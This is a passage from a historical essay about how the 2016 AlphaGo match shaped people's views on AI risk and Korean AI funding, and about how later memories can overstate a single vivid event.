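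After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note at the top of his post saying that the loss had "at least partially invalidated" it. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that the period in which a machine is better than people but still beatable might be longer than he had assumed. A critic replied that the 4–1 score simply meant AlphaGo was somewhat better than Lee, but not by a lot.

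The match mostly confirmed what Yudkowsky already believed, by his own account. In another Facebook post from 2016, he wrote that he already found it obvious that progress could come in sudden jumps, and that the new evidence was valuable because more people could interpret it. He didn't propose a new organisation in the March post, and MIRI was sixteen years old by then. The only change of direction he mentioned was that MIRI was just starting to consider AI systems that improve themselves little or not at all, and he didn't attribute that to AlphaGo.

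His opinion did influence others. In the forum thread *[Link] AlphaGo*, somebody asked how important the Fan Hui result was, and one answer was simply that Yudkowsky thought it was a big deal. Another forum user complained that people were changing their minds because of Yudkowsky's Facebook posts rather than anything experts had said. For those readers, AlphaGo's effect depended on who was interpreting it. In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a thread from the match itself, one participant was unimpressed by neural networks and expected them to do the "complex but boring" parts of a real AI, such as recognising images. Others argued over whether MIRI would be more effective if it did AI research of its own, which they could have debated just as well in 2014.

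### Later memoirs and the problem of memory

Two later accounts describe changes of mind or career in more personal terms. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, the writer recalls not expecting to see AI of the kind found in science fiction within a lifetime "[u]ntil I heard about deep learning". The writer links the change to progress across a whole field rather than to a single match.

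*My Path to Machine Learning* comes closer to crediting Go with a career decision. The writer spent months in 2016 building a neural network that played Go, met AlphaGo's lead programmer, Aja Huang, at the US Go Congress that August, and then spent three months at a programmers' retreat in New York. The account is fairly convincing because it gives dated steps and not just a feeling of inspiration, but the steps led to a career in machine learning, not in safety. Neither Karnofsky's retrospective nor Jan Leike's 2018 interview presents the AlphaGo match as a turning point.

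When people recall why they changed their minds, they tend to credit events like AlphaGo. A programmer might read *Superintelligence* in 2014, argue about it with colleagues through 2015, watch the Seoul games in 2016, and leave her job in 2017 to work on AI policy. In 2026, a journalist writing about the tenth anniversary of the match asks her when she changed her mind. She probably can't date the arguments with her colleagues, but the date of Lee Sedol's defeat is well known. She can honestly say that AlphaGo convinced her, even if she was already mostly convinced by then. The journalist is also more likely to quote her than a colleague who has no story about Go, so a collection of such interviews would overstate AlphaGo's effect even if every memory were accurate.

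Musk's testimony about Larry Page's insult is an example of a vivid event displacing a duller explanation, the one found in the 2015 emails.

People can also remember a real change but attribute it to the wrong match. In a later online discussion, readers checked Yudkowsky's recollection of how a group of skilled forecasters had reacted to AlphaGo. The forecasters had raised their estimate from about 20 to about 90 percent, but one reader concluded that they did so because of the news about Fan Hui, not the games against Lee. The difference is trivial for most purposes, but it would determine whether the match could have caused a decision made in February 2016.

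Accounts of South Korea's funding also became simpler over time. In the week of the match, the press reported that a ministry was speeding up a plan it had already scheduled. *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea* (Zhang, 2016), published that July, connected the ministry's new AI programmes with its policies for a "Creative Economy" and a "Software Centric Society", though Zhang may have written this before the games. In 2017 or later, the economist Park Dae-keun told the NZ Herald that before the match "they didn't pay much attention" to AI. In 2023, McFaul and colleagues introduced the trillion won as an announcement two days after the match and did not mention the earlier schedule. Their account is correct, but someone who read only that would think the plan originated with the match. The trend is not uniform, since Lee Dong-wook had already described the match as the occasion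 for the strategy in 2016, but he also worked out how much of the money was new, which later accounts left out.

This problem especially affects founders of organisations that began after March 2016. Any of them could have followed the games, so the order and channel conditions rule none of them out, and a founder's statement that AlphaGo was the inspiration is often the only evidence that it affected the decision. A resignation letter or a message to a co-founder from that spring would be stronger evidence than an interview ten years later, particularly if an earlier message showed that the same person had planned to do something else.
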